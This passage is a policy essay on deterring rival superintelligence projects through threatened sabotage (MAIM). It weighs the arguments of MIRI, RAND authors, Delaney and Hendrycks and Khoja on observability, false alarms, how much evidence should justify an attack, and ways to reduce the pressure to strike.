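Sabotage may not deny a rival much. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that a developer could go back to the last copy of its model saved before the damage. In the war games the paper's author had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but never stopped it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

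Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier training needs data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground, and that protecting them would take their owners a lot of time and effort. Even a state determined to race would have to spend resources on protection, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks the argument into three steps, taking the United States as the leader. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American development by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance of all three happening.

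### Why sabotage needs better evidence than racing does

A state that wants to stop a dangerous project by force has to know that the project exists and how far it has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in a magazine that Hendrycks edits, gives four reasons to doubt that it would:

- Chips and data centres are a poor guide to progress, which also depends on better algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed relatively little hardware.
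- Progress may come in sudden jumps that are over before spies can report them.
- Many laboratories at many sites could be doing the work.
- Spying can itself provoke a crisis, and a state can use what it learns to speed up its own project.

Poor evidence leads to two kinds of mistake, and both cost more when the response is sabotage:

| Mistake | If the response is to race | If the response is sabotage |
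|---|---|---|
| Missing a real breach | The cheat gains a lasting lead | The cheat may become dominant before anyone tries to stop it |
| Acting on a false alarm | Both sides give up restraint for nothing | An attack on a harmless project, followed by retaliation |

In AI Frontiers' example of a false alarm, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud-computing service. In its example of a missed breach, American spies fail to notice that China has adopted a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence first.

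How much evidence a state will demand before attacking depends on the harm from ignoring a real breach (M) and the harm from attacking over a false one (F). If an attack would work, it has a lower expected harm than holding back when the probability of a breach is above F/(F + M). If a missed breach is nine times as bad as a mistaken attack, that threshold is 10 per cent, and a government that already put the chance of cheating at 30 per cent would attack without waiting for an alarm. If the mistaken attack is nine times as bad, perhaps because it could lead to nuclear war, the threshold is 90 per cent. The same government would still be far below that threshold after seeing an apparent jump in its rival's AI progress.

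Two governments could apply this rule to the same evidence and reach opposite decisions. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. They add that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis. Each side may also reason that its rival is about to attack and that it should attack first. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

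Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but they argue that these problems aren't unique to MAIM, because any race to superintelligence would frighten states that can't see what their rivals are doing. They think escalation ladders, talks about which activities are unacceptable, and verification would make an unplanned attack less likely. This is a good argument for talks and verification, but it doesn't show that a state should threaten sabotage while its evidence is still poor.

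They also disagree with critics about how much time rivals would have to act. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They say most projections put superintelligence months to years after a recursion begins, which would leave rivals plenty of time. MIRI thinks the process could plausibly be too fast for anyone to identify and respond to. If it took six months, a 90-day breach lag and two weeks of deliberation would leave rivals about two and a half months to climb the escalation ladder. If it took three months, they would have no time left.

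The start of such a recursion would also be hard to recognise. MIRI expects AI's contribution to research to grow smoothly, so a developer could approach the limit in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need a precise limit. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test where that threshold lies. But a vague limit leaves more room for false alarms, because the state making the threat must also decide whether its rival has crossed it.

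MIRI identifies another problem with using threats to obtain inspections. A state can convincingly threaten to attack forbidden projects only if it can tell which projects are forbidden, and it needs the inspections to do that. MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres, which outsiders can see more easily. This would delay some of AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

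### Reducing the pressure to attack

Security against theft can make these problems worse. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might advise developers not to seek the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rival states could still see what they were doing. If the security work behind Anthropic's November postponement succeeds, foreign spies will probably also find it harder to learn when training starts. Agreed inspections could restore some of that visibility without exposing the weights.

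A state can also give its rivals less reason to fear a missed breach. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores how the United States could lower the risk of preventive war by convincing adversaries that it would not use a decisive AI advantage to trample them. If this reassurance reduced M in the calculation above from nine times F to equal F, the probability of a breach needed to justify an attack would rise from 10 to 50 per cent. Delaney doubts that a state could bind itself so firmly in advance, because the usual international pressures would no longer restrain it once it was dominant.

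Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while both improve their intelligence gathering and prepare their societies to withstand AI-related harm. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so that neither side faces a single moment when it must strike or lose. He also proposes hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure so that an enemy can't destroy it. This would make a surprise attack less tempting, but a secret restart would be harder to find.
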